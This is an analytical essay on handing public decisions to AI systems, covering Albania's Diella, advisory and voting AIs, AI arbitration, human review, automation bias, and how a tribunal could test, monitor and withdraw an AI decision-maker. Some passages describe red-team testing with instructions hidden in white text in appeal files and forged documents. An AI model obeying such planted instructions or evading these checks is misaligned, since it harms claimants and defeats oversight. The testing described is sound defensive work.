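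Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they wanted to decide the merits and thought only a natural person could be a minister, because a minister bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that the title was merely a political choice or a matter of image. The majority's reading of the decrees seems sound, since the decrees give Diella no powers. But the dissenters have a point about the title, because a citizen who receives a document with a minister's seal will reasonably assume that a minister is responsible for it and may not know to hold someone else responsible.

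### A cabinet adviser, a director and an arbitrator

Other institutions have given AI systems less dramatic roles. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National AI System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Advising is the lowest grade of power, and the ministers still adopt the decisions.

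In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board with a vote. That vote may not be legally valid, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to sit on boards. If the human directors split evenly and SKAI broke the tie, the losing side would have an obvious ground to challenge the result. When the human directors have a majority without SKAI, its vote is more like published advice.

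The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that parties want decided on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the award.

| System | What it may do | Who makes the decision binding |
|---|---|---|
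| Diella, Albania | Process data, with procurement as its intended field | The responsible official or public body |
| National AI System, UAE | Advise the cabinet and public boards | Ministers and board members |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Vote, according to the fund | The human directors, unless its vote has legal force |
| AI arbitrator, United States | Analyse claims and draft an award | A human arbitrator |

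Arbitration is the best model for handing real decisions to a machine, because the parties choose their arbitrator. People who dislike the idea can choose a human arbitrator, whereas a benefit claimant can't choose another benefits office. But French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, even if the parties would prefer a machine.

Human review of the system's draft is also important in arbitration because courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes. American courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, and seldom because she misread the contract. If the system misreads the contract and the human arbitrator signs the award, the losing party will probably be bound by it.

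### Whether a persuasive opinion is enough

In each of these cases a person still makes the decision binding, or probably does. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that this need not always be so. He proposed a competition in which a computer and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts would compare the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the computer's opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as the average judge's, Volokh would be willing to let it judge.

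He argues that we should care about the quality of a judgment and not the process that produced it. Lawyers already assess judges mainly by the opinions they write. His test also works without an answer key, because experienced judges can say which argument they find more convincing.

Volokh's test would be much better than the Polish procurement exam, whose examiners knew that machines had written some of the judgments. But a model can write an acceptable justification for either answer in a borderline appeal, so it could pass even if the claimants' birthplaces had determined the results. This problem matters more as models get better at writing. A panel would have to examine how the system decides matched cases as well as how well it defends its decisions.

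Opinions also contain their writer's version of the facts. If a judgment leaves out the medical report that helps the claimant, a panel that reads only the judgment may find it very convincing. The experts would need the whole file and time to check it, which makes the competition expensive but still possible.

Some critics would object even if the system passed a perfect test. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be put on trial too, but a machine could not, so it would exercise power over people without being subject to that power itself.

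This argument is strong for criminal punishment, where a decision also expresses a community's condemnation. It is weaker for checking whether a claimant's income was under £1,500 a month. Most claimants would probably prefer a correct answer from a machine to a wrong one from an official who could have been a claimant too. Role reversal is also often unlikely, since a healthy, well-paid judge may never need the benefit she refuses.

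Kerr and Mathen (2014) raise a further objection, about understanding, in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, drawing on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart thought that legal officials must take an "internal point of view", which means accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct and not just observing or predicting what others do with it. On this view, a system that produces perfect opinions by imitating judges would still not be judging.

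Volokh would presumably reply, as Chen and his colleagues did in *Nature*, that we also judge people's understanding by their behaviour. For practical purposes that seems right, as long as the test covers enough of the job, including noticing missing evidence. If a system kept passing such tests, a tribunal would have little reason to refuse its help over a disagreement about what understanding is.

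Legitimacy is harder to replace with a test score. Volokh's competition could show that a system deserves an appointment, but the panel's judges have no power to appoint it. A legislature could appoint it where the constitution allows, and voters could remove legislators who chose badly. The law would still need to specify who is responsible for the system's decisions, as the British benefits statute did in 1998 by requiring a responsible officer for each computer.

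## What human review adds

Making an officer responsible for a computer's decision gives people someone to hold to account, but it doesn't improve the decision. The usual answer to doubts about a system's competence is to have the system propose decisions and a person make them. This is attractive because a tribunal could start using a system before knowing exactly how good it is, and rely on a judge to catch the mistakes. How many mistakes the judge catches depends on her working conditions as well as her ability.

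### What a reviewer needs

An official who signs 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can do 15 a day, and the office needs 13 more people like her. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, as saying that people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. An office that bought a system to save time will be reluctant to spend that time checking it.

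The reviewer also needs information that the system lacked or left out. If she reads only the draft, she can tell whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but not whether the draft omits a medical report. If she has the whole file, she can find the report. At a hearing, she can learn things that were never in the file, such as how the appellant manages on a bad day.

A human reviewer needs enough skill to decide the case herself, and some knowledge of how this particular system goes wrong. That skill may fade if she spends years approving the AI's drafts, and new recruits who have only ever reviewed drafts may never acquire it.

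Finally, the official must be free to disagree with the system. Even if she has the legal authority to override it, her office can discourage her from doing so, for example by asking for a written explanation when she rejects a draft but not when she accepts one. She may also expect more blame for a mistake made against the system's advice than for one made by following it.

### How many errors remain

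Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them and misses 300. She also overturns 95 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 395 wrong decisions, or about 4%.

This is the same calculation as for a model that checks its own steps, with a person doing the checking. If the system's error rate stays at 5% and she still spoils 1% of its correct decisions, the result depends on the catch rate as follows:

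| Errors caught | Wrong decisions per 10,000 | Change from no review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 595 | 95 more |
| 10% | 545 | 45 more |
| 19% | 500 | None |
| 40% | 395 | 105 fewer |
| 80% | 195 | 305 fewer |

Review therefore adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer catches fewer than 19% of the original errors. The threshold rises if she wrongly overturns more correct decisions. If she overturned 3% of them instead of 1%, catching 40% of the errors would leave 585 wrong decisions, which is more than with no review. A reviewer who approves everything adds no errors, but the error rate stays at 5% and the office still pays for her time.

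These rates are invented, and a simple count gives every error the same weight. An office may care more about wrongful refusals than wrongful awards, because being unable to pay rent harms a person more than a mistaken payment harms the budget. It could then have officials check only the refusals, but nobody would be checking for wrongful awards.

### Whether people defer to the machine

The best-known worry about human review is automation bias, or accepting the machine's output too readily. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested one form of it, deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that came from either an algorithm or a human expert and conflicted with other evidence. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more, either among members of the public (605 people in the first experiment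 and 904 in the second) or among 1,345 civil servants in the third.

This is some reassurance, but people may have leaned too heavily on both kinds of advice. The comparison would not detect that.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called *selective adherence*. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

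Selective adherence could make a system less fair even while review makes it more accurate. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 50 claimants born in the country and 50 born abroad. Officials catch half of the mistakes in the first group but only a fifth in the second, because refusals in that group seem more plausible to them. Review then cuts the total from 100 wrongful refusals to 65, but leaves 25 in the first group and 40 in the second.

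Snow's interviews with frontline officials, in *From satisficing to artificing*, also suggest that most combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence here, because people often don't know what influenced them and officials have little reason to admit that they stopped checking.

Deference can be useful. *Government by AI* (2025), an article from the anti-corruption research centre U4 about Albania's virtual minister, argues that relying on consistent, transparent rules can reduce officials' discretion in procurement. Officials with less discretion have less to offer in return for a bribe. But the article also warns that automation bias can hide corruption, for example if officials dismiss irregularities in a tender as coincidence. The benefit depends on the rules not being corrupt themselves, which is hard for an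 official who defers to them to notice.

### People and machines together

Even a reviewer who neither defers to the system nor discriminates may not improve on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The review expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. A value of 0.2 is considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

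Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If the law requires a human decision, a tribunal's alternative to a judge with AI is a judge without it, so the first result is encouraging. To find out what the judge adds to the system, the tribunal should compare the combination with the system alone.

That comparison depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI did better, adding people led to a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

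Three of the tasks came from one group of researchers, who used the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues give the results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People raised accuracy on the bird pictures from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The likely explanation is that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI.

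Popular remedies such as showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. A draft judgment with reasons is in effect a decision with an explanation, so the reasons may not make the judge much better at spotting mistakes.

The kind of task mattered more. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from fixed options, as an official does when awarding or refusing a claim. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain, taken by itself, could be due to chance. In nearly all the experiments, the AI recommended a complete answer and a person made the final choice. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed an average gain, but it is far too uncertain to rely on. Still, dividing the work suits a tribunal, where software could work out deadlines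 and fees while the judge decides whom to believe.

These averages cover very different experiments, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers, so they can't predict the result in a particular office. The experiments also came out before mid-2023, and today's frontier models are much more capable and can write a full decision in fluent legal prose. If the old pattern holds, human review will lower accuracy on more tasks as models improve. Reviewers may also find it harder to reject a well-written draft than a bare score, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

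### The argument over oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people can't. He also concluded that the policies can make things worse, because a promise of human oversight gives governments a false sense of security and so makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved its output.

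A 2016 American case fits his argument. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score, but that freedom is not evidence of how often they would recognise a wrong one.

Supporters of review can reply that bad review is a reason to design and test it better. An office could do this in at least three ways.

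A reviewer can write down a provisional decision before she sees the system's. This keeps the system's advice from shaping her first reading of the file, and it lets the office check later whether the changes she made after seeing the advice were improvements. But it also removes most of the time the system would save, since she has to decide the case herself. An office could limit the lost time by doing this for a random tenth of its files.

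To test reviewers by seeding errors, the office inserts drafts with known mistakes among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 100, the true catch rate for such mistakes is probably between 30% and 50%. The office must also include drafts it knows to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, such as a missing report or an outdated rule, and someone must remove the planted drafts before any reach a claimant.

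In a random audit, an independent panel decides a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the earlier decisions. This catches kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant as a test, but it needs many cases. If the panel found errors in 4% of 400 decisions, the true rate could be from about 2% to 6%, so the audit couldn't show whether review had lowered it from 5%.

Green's own proposal is closer to this reply than his criticism suggests. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to examine the case, and a democratic body to approve it before the agency goes ahead. His dispute with supporters of review is therefore mainly about the burden of proof. He seems right to put it on the agency, because an agency that doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers catch has no grounds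 for claiming that they make the system safe.

Testing addresses only part of his objection, though. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in a system that predicts which families will commit benefit fraud. That result wouldn't show whether the government should treat families as suspects on the basis of a prediction, and it could even make the scheme harder to oppose.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

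Review becomes less useful as systems improve, even if the reviewer's ability doesn't change. If the same reviewer, who catches 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct decisions, checks a system that is wrong in 1% of cases, then in 10,000 cases she corrects 40 of its 100 errors and creates 99 new ones, leaving 159. To avoid adding errors overall, she would have to catch at least 99% of the system's errors. She might overturn fewer decisions as she came to trust the system, but she would then probably miss more errors.

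A reviewer also has less reason to trust her own disagreement when the system is more accurate than she is. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, she would decide 90% of cases correctly, the system decides 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14% of cases, and the system will be right in about two-thirds of those. If she always followed her own view, accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

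Her disagreement is still a useful warning. In this example, she and the system are both wrong in only 0.5% of cases, so nearly all the system's errors are in the 14% of cases where they disagree. If a panel of senior judges decided those cases and got 85% of them right, total errors would fall to 2.6%, about half of what the system makes alone. The real gain would be smaller, since some cases are hard for everyone. A tribunal can therefore benefit from reviewers who are less accurate than the system, as long as their disagreement sends a case to someone else instead of deciding it.

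A reviewer can make some checks without being as good as the system at the whole task. A clerk who couldn't write the judgment can confirm that the cited provisions exist and that the dates and sums are right. The office can run the file again with the claimant's birthplace changed to see whether the result changes. It can also send the claimant the draft's account of the facts before deciding. She knows better than any judge whether she can walk 200 metres, though she has a stake in the answer.

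A second AI model could check every draft cheaply, but the check would be useful only if that model made different mistakes from the first and was strict enough to reject bad drafts. GPT-4o was too lenient when it passed all three of the failed judgments in the Polish exam.

These checks work best on facts and rules, and help much less in deciding whether three days in hospital is a good enough reason for missing a deadline. If a reviewer and a generally more accurate system disagree about that, the system's record on questions with clear answers is only weak evidence that the reviewer is wrong.

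## How to test a system for one role

How much a reviewer adds depends on how often the system is wrong, and a public body can measure its error rate before giving it any power. Suppose a tribunal decides 20,000 benefit appeals a year on paper files. Each of its 40 judges decides about 500 appeals and gets 10% of them wrong, so the tribunal makes about 2,000 wrong decisions a year. A supplier offers a system that would decide the appeals itself, and either side could then ask for a judge to decide again. The legislature has already allowed this.

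The tribunal would be under pressure to accept. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that British tribunals received 55% more social security and child support appeals in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025. They closed only 9% more, and the number of open cases rose by 63% over the year. Delay harms people even when the eventual decision is correct.

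### What to settle before the trial

The tribunal starts by recording the exact version of the system it will test and listing the system's powers. In this trial the system can read the appeal file, search the database and write a decision, but it can't contact a hospital, open other government records or send a letter. The contract requires the supplier to keep this version available and to announce any change.

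A full trial for every update would be impractical. Instead, the tribunal can run the new version on the stored files and have judges examine the decisions that changed. This works only if the supplier hasn't used those files for training, so the contract should forbid that too.

The next step is to list the role's duties. American officials already have such a list for unemployment benefit appeals. According to the US Department of Labor, federal law entitles anyone refused the benefit to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, so its *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011) covers both the hearing and the written decision. The *Lower Authority Appeals Quality Review State Evaluation Score Sheet* (2017) has 31 criteria, including whether the official obtained the available evidence, whether that evidence supports the findings, and whether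 the decision is understandable. Only the last eight concern the written decision, and most of the others concern the hearing. A trial on paper files would therefore leave most of these duties untested, and the tribunal couldn't use a good result to justify letting the system run hearings.

The tribunal uses the judges who now decide these appeals as its human standard. It also sets a margin, which is how much worse than the judges the system may be and still pass. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to 400 more wrong decisions a year. Shorter waiting times might justify that, but the choice affects people's benefits, and the tribunal should publish the margin before anyone sees the results.

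The tribunal also defines serious errors, which it will count separately. A decision is seriously wrong if the decision-maker:

- relied on a law or document that doesn't exist, or on a rule that didn't apply;
- overlooked a document that would have changed the result;
- refused money for basic needs when the file clearly showed that the person was entitled to it;
- followed an instruction that one side had hidden in its documents.

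Two of these resemble faults that Nevada's employment agency found when it tested a Google system on unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the system sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and didn't gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said both problems had since been fixed.

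### Running the trial and grading the decisions

A *shadow trial* is a test in which a system decides real cases but its decisions have no effect. The tribunal sends the system unedited copies of a random third of its new appeals until the system has 3,000, which takes about five and a half months. A judge decides each appeal in the usual way without seeing the system's answer. An office outside the project stores both decisions until grading begins.

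Testing on old appeals, as Nevada did, is quicker, but the model's training data may include their outcomes. New appeals avoid this problem because no outcome exists yet when the system decides.

One senior judge from another region then reads each file and both decisions, presented in the same template and in random order, and looks for serious errors. A panel of three decides the appeals where the two decisions reached opposite results. The tribunal mixes in an equal number where the decisions agreed, so that panel members can't tell which appeals are in dispute. The panel members decide each appeal from the file before they read either decision. Afterwards they guess which decision the machine wrote. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed, and their marks may partly reflect their opinion of machines.

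The United States already uses part of this procedure to check first-level decisions on unemployment claims. Under the Department of Labor's *Conducting the Review*, the second reviewer may not see the first reviewer's scores. The two then compare results element by element, and if they can't agree, the case goes to a third person.

### How many cases the tribunal needs

Suppose the senior judge finds no serious errors by the system in n appeals. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. A few serious errors raise the bound:

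| Serious errors found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Errors a year | Upper bound with 3,000 cases | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 200 | 0.10% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 320 | 0.16% | 32 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 420 | 0.21% | 42 |

A system could have a perfect record in 300 cases and still make 200 serious errors a year. The tribunal could require a perfect record in 3,000 cases, but a system that made only ten serious errors a year would pass that test just 22% of the time. If the tribunal allowed one serious error, the same system would pass 56% of the time, and the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would still be below 0.2%.

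These bounds also depend on the senior judge noticing every serious error. If she notices only four in five, a clean result in 3,000 cases is consistent with up to 25 serious errors a year instead of 20. Related cases weaken the evidence much more. Suppose the appeals come in batches of ten that raise the same point, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. The effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so 3,000 appeals provide about as much evidence as 1,070 independent ones. Running the same appeal ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases either.

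Comparing ordinary errors takes a different calculation. If the system and the judges are equally accurate, and separate groups of appeals go to each, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

In this formula, p is the error rate and m is the margin. The value 1.645 gives a system exactly 2 points worse than the judges at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a system as good as the judges an 80% chance. With p at 10% and m at 2 points, n is about 2,800, so the tribunal would need about 5,600 appeals in all. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many.

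In the shadow trial the judge and the system decide the same appeals, so 2,800 are enough even if their errors are unrelated. In practice some appeals will probably be hard for both. Suppose both are wrong in 5% of appeals, only the judge in another 5%, and only the system in a further 5%. Only the 10% of appeals where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Replacing 2p(1 − p) with 0.10 reduces the number needed to about 1,550.

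The tribunal still uses 3,000 appeals because of the serious errors. If the panel finds the judges wrong in 150 of the disputed appeals, the system passes with up to 180 errors. The system must therefore be no more than 1 percentage point worse than the judges in the trial to show that its true error rate is less than 2 points worse.

Disagreement among senior judges further increases the number of appeals needed. Let q be the share of disputed appeals in which the panel prefers the wrong result. A true gap of 2 points looks like only 2 × (1 − 2q) points, and the number of appeals needed is multiplied by 1 / (1 − 2q)². If q is 10%, the trial needs about 2,400 appeals instead of 1,550. If q is 20%, it needs about 4,300, which is more than it has. The tribunal can estimate q by giving some disputed appeals to two panels. If both panels are equally good and their mistakes are independent, agreement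 on 82% of these appeals implies that q is 10%.

More panels don't help with an appeal about whether three days in hospital excuse a missed deadline, because there may be no right answer. The tribunal should report such appeals separately and ask only whether a reasonable judge could have reached each decision.

### Small groups and hostile files

A system can do well on average but badly for one group. Suppose 10% of appellants need their documents translated. The trial would include about 300 of them, enough to rule out a gap of 4.5 points but not one of 2 points. Testing this group to the full standard would take 1,550 appeals, which is every appeal the group lodges in about nine months. Collecting that many from a group that makes up 2% of appellants would take nearly four years.

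Testing many groups also makes an equally good system more likely to fail. If it had to pass a test for each of ten groups, with an 80% chance on each test, it would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The tribunal therefore has to choose a few groups in advance, such as people with translated files and people without an adviser. For the others, it can rerun files with one detail changed, such as the claimant's birthplace. This needs no panel, but it misses disadvantages that come from how people write.

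Hostile files need a separate test, because people in the shadow trial are still writing for a human judge. The tribunal could pay benefits advisers and security specialists to alter 200 files. They might hide instructions in white text, forge a consultant's letter or add phrases that seem to win appeals.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the result because attackers won't choose their methods at random, and once one adviser finds a trick that works, hundreds of clients can use it. If any attack works reliably, the tribunal should require a repair and then hire different people to look for another attack.

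Even a system that passes all these tests should start with a limited number of cases. The tribunal might give it 1,000 live appeals in the first year, with a judge checking each decision before it goes out. People will then know that a machine reads their letters, and the tribunal can see whether they write differently.

### When to withdraw it

Before launch, the tribunal decides what would make it suspend the system. It then audits 100 random decisions a month and suspends the system if 17 or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 10%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the rate rose to 15%, the tribunal would take about three months on average to notice. At full caseload, the system would make about 250 extra wrong decisions in that time, which the tribunal would have to find and reopen.

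The tribunal should respond to some events without waiting for the monthly count. It suspends the system at once if the supplier changes the version without notice or if the system follows a hidden instruction. After a serious error, it stops using the system for that kind of appeal until someone has found the cause. When a new statute takes effect, judges decide the appeals under it until the tribunal has tested the system on the new rules.

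The tribunal also has to be able to withdraw the system in practice. If it did so at full scale, judges would suddenly have to decide nearly 1,700 more appeals a month. If the tribunal has let most of its judges go to save money, it will be tempted to keep a failing system. Someone other than the person who promised the savings should have the power to suspend it.

Amsterdam has shown that a city can act on the results of a pilot. It developed Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised the algorithm when tests revealed bias, found bias again in the live pilot, including against women, and scrapped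 it. The pilot revealed a problem that the earlier tests and repairs had not solved, which is a good reason to run a pilot even after a system has been tested and revised.

### What the trial costs

The judges' decisions cost nothing extra, because the tribunal has to decide those appeals anyway. If the senior judge spends an hour and a half grading each of the 3,000 appeals, that takes 4,500 hours. If the three panel members each spend two hours on about 600 appeals, that takes another 3,600 hours. At an invented rate of £100 an hour, grading would cost £810,000. The tests on small groups and hostile files would add to that.

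If a judge now spends two hours on each appeal, the tribunal pays about £4 million a year for decisions, and the trial costs about a fifth of that. A tribunal with 1,000 appeals a year pays only £200,000 for decisions. The same trial would cost it four times that amount, and collecting the cases alone would take three years. Small tribunals that apply the same law would do better to share a trial.

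For comparison, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reports that Nevada's project costs $2.6 million in total, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026. Reviewing the rulings also uses up some of the time saved. The Nevada Independent reports that the system can produce a ruling in five minutes, but staff can take another 10 to 30 minutes to check it. Deciding an appeal without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so simple appeals might take longer than before.

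### What public bodies do now

Nevada's contract requires the system to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. A number in a contract is better than a promise of high quality, but the number of test cases matters too. If staff reviewed the system's decisions in 100 appeals and judged 90 correct, the true rate could be from about 83% to 94%. The newspaper's account also gives no error rate for the human referees, so a reader can't tell whether 90% would be an improvement.

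In 2024, asylum officials at Britain's Home Office tried a language model that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases in which officials had the tool with 95 in which they didn't. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality.

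That is weak evidence that the tool did no harm. Even if reviewers had checked every case, and officials normally made mistakes in 10% of them, groups of this size could reliably rule out only a drop of about nine points or more. Technical specialists had also read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial tested the tool together with those specialists. It can't show what happens when an official receives a bad summary. The Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test outcomes for every group and recommends monitoring and a larger evaluation.

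A year later, a member of parliament asked how accurate these tools were. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), gave the same figures and added that the Cabinet Office's evaluation team had agreed the methods. The department had not yet rolled out the summarisation tool, so it still had time to run a bigger trial.

Britain's benefits department is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, but this condition has no numerical threshold. One possible threshold is the article's figure for existing reviews, since researchers found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error. The department could commit to dropping the model if its selections did no better.

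Judges are more cautious about AI in principle than in practice. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales promised "strict safeguards and robust testing" for AI that supports judges without replacing them, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Immigration judges already had permission to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that they may not use it for analysis but may ask it whether a draft has left out any evidence or arguments. It would be easy to test that check by removing a known point from each of 300 old drafts and counting how often Copilot flagged the omission.

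American federal agencies have the most detailed duties. A White House memorandum of April 2025, summarised in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires them to manage the risks of high-impact AI. This includes AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision about benefits, even if a person oversees the AI. Agencies must test such a system before using it, have someone outside the project review the assessment, and have a named official sign to accept the risk. They must also monitor the system and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum practices. Limited pilots can be exempt. The rules don't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so an agency could comply after testing 100 cases or 3,000.

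A *safety case* would make such a gap easier to see. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The tribunal's main claim might be that the system will make fewer than 40 serious errors a year. The tribunal would then have to list the assumptions behind that claim, for example that the live version is the tested one, that the senior judge notices most serious errors, and that judges can take over within a week. A critic could then attack the weakest assumption directly.

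### Whether people should face the same test

Human judges never have to decide 3,000 appeals in a blind trial before they start work, so supporters of AI can fairly complain about a double standard, especially if the judges turn out to be wrong in 10% of cases.

Some institutions do check their officials, so the complaint is not quite accurate. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019), American states with fewer than 40,000 unemployment appeals a year review 20 decisions a quarter, and larger states review 40. *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* explains that at least 80% of the sampled cases must reach a set score. But a tribunal with 40 judges and 20,000 appeals a year would review only 80 of them, an average of two per judge. A sample that size can reveal something about the tribunal as a whole but almost nothing about any one judge.

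The better reply is that a bad system would affect all 20,000 of this tribunal's appeals a year, whereas a bad judge affects 500. Her colleagues' decisions may also expose her mistakes, but there would be no other decisions to compare with the system's.

The complaint is still partly right, because testing takes time. If the system would get only 6% of appeals wrong, each year of delay means 800 wrong decisions that it could have prevented. The tribunal can prevent some of these errors by phasing the system in once the first results are clearly good. It should also act on what it learns about its judges, since the trial tests them as carefully as the system. If they often overlook medical reports, the tribunal can address that even if it rejects the system.

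### Ministers and central bankers

The design requires thousands of similar cases and a panel that can say which decisions were wrong, and a central banker has neither. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve each hold eight scheduled votes on interest rates a year, so a five-year shadow trial would produce 40 decisions. Even if none of them were seriously wrong, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be 7.5%. The actual bound would be higher because each decision depends on the one before.

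Feedback is also slow. A change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect on inflation, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model several times. If inflation falls after the system recommends an increase, nobody can see whether it would have fallen anyway. A minister's choices are even harder to judge, because people disagree about which results they want.

Testing a system on past decisions proves little if its training data includes the outcomes. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, for example, could give good advice about that year by drawing on what happened next. A simulated economy avoids this problem and can supply thousands of decisions, but the system may only be learning the simulation's assumptions.

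Parts of these jobs can still be tested properly. A central bank could score the system's forecasts each month. If the system gives a 70% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, roughly 127 to 153 of them should happen. A ministry could check the system's briefings for errors and omissions, and test whether its advice changes when someone reorders the options or swaps the names of the political parties. It could also test the system with a forged statistic or with lobbyists' documents that contain hidden instructions.

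Good results on these tests would support using the system to prepare forecasts and briefings that officials can check. But they couldn't show that its policy choices would turn out better than a minister's, however many briefings it got right.
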